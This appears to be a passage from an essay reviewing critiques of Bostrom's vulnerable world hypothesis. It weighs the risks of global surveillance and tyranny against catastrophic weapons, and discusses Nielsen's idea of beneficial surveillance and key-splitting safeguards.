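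Kelly's claim is more plausible than it sounds, since one arsonist could have burned down much of an ancient city. But the absence of a trend so far is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented, and a permanently vulnerable world is one where we assume such a weapon exists. Hanson's better point is that "bad cases make bad law". He argues that people who consider unlikely disasters that more government could prevent should also consider those it could cause, and he thinks both are very hard to weigh. He would rather improve the quality of governance, so that people could get its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

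Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide surveillance isn't a good idea as things stand. That is reasonable for now, but it would be less reassuring if anybody could make a weapon that needed to succeed only once, because one person who wanted a catastrophe would be enough to cause it.

Tabarrok argues in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* that a global surveillance state would probably increase total risk. He notes that states caused the human-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodia's. If 15 percent of the world's population resisted a global state and it executed them all, it would cause the devastation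 it was supposed to prevent.

He expects such a state to suppress inventions that might threaten its rulers and to search for terrible new weapons that would help it keep control. A narrow group might also seize it, and even a well-meaning state might not use its powers sensibly. Many governments, for example, subsidize fossil fuels even though they could tax them.

Technological maturity would greatly weaken two of these objections, since few important inventions would be left to suppress and few new weapons left to find. The others would remain, and capture by a narrow group would be worse because it might be permanent. Bostrom himself imagines rulers whose AI police could crush any revolt and whose robots could replace their workers, so that they would no longer lose anything by killing most of their own people. He adds that rulers this secure would usually have less reason to do it.

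In the discussion of his essay, Tabarrok says that a good enough antidote would work in place of surveillance, even against a pathogen that could kill billions. He is right wherever an antidote is possible, but there is no antidote to a permanent vulnerability.

Whether a world state would make people safer in that case depends on how dangerous the weapon is without it. Suppose the weapon has a 50 percent chance per century of causing a catastrophe, and policing removes nine tenths of that risk. The state then reduces the total risk if it adds less than 45 percentage points of its own. If the weapon's risk is only 5 percent per century, the state must add less than 4.5 points to reduce the total. This comparison counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out the misery of living under a permanent tyranny.

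The forum post *Mike Huemer on the case for tyranny* quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer as saying that defense is generally a losing game. He therefore includes tyranny among the possible outcomes, although he has defended anarchism. He writes that everyone, especially government officials, might have to live under close monitoring, and he asks readers to suggest a better alternative.

The post replies that tyranny would create a single point of failure and leave the rulers accountable to no one. Monitoring the officials, as Huemer suggests, would be essential. If 1 percent of the world's population worked as monitors and one person in a million wanted to destroy civilization, about 80 monitors would want to. Replacing the monitors with AI systems would avoid this problem, but everyone's safety would then depend on the systems or whoever controlled them.

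### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen would be extremely hesitant to accept Bostrom's panopticon, and he suspects there are alternatives. But he thinks people shouldn't dismiss surveillance by reflex. He asks whether anyone could design a system that detects and suppresses catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are now, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. The system would have to protect many kinds of privacy and let people develop most science and technology.

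He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done, considering how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical citizen. This is only mildly encouraging, because Apple has to compete for customers and obey courts it doesn't control, and a world government might not have to do either.

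Nielsen's stronger argument is that hardly anybody has tried to design surveillance to benefit the people being watched. Most surveillance organizations have little outside oversight, rarely share the work among groups with different motives, and often face no effective competition. He therefore expects that some fairly obvious changes could prevent many of the worst abuses. He also thinks surveillance is naturally a monopoly, so competition may be hard to arrange, but rival organizations could at least inspect the same system.

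Bostrom has a similar idea, which he calls structured transparency. Several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. Cryptography can already enforce part of this. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, while any two learn nothing about it.

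Suppose each of the five has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt, and could misuse the key together, is about 0.9 percent. Requiring all five to agree would cut this to 1 in 100,000. But if each also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a necessary search, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41 percent. Neither rule would help much if the same government appointed all five.

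Policing also depends on how long an attack takes to prepare. If it takes a year, the key holders can examine the evidence, ask for more and let a court review their decision, but if it takes an afternoon, software might have to intervene before any of them had read the evidence. Liberal institutions could probably cope with a permanent vulnerability to attacks that take a long time to prepare, but people would have to trust the software to stop the faster ones.
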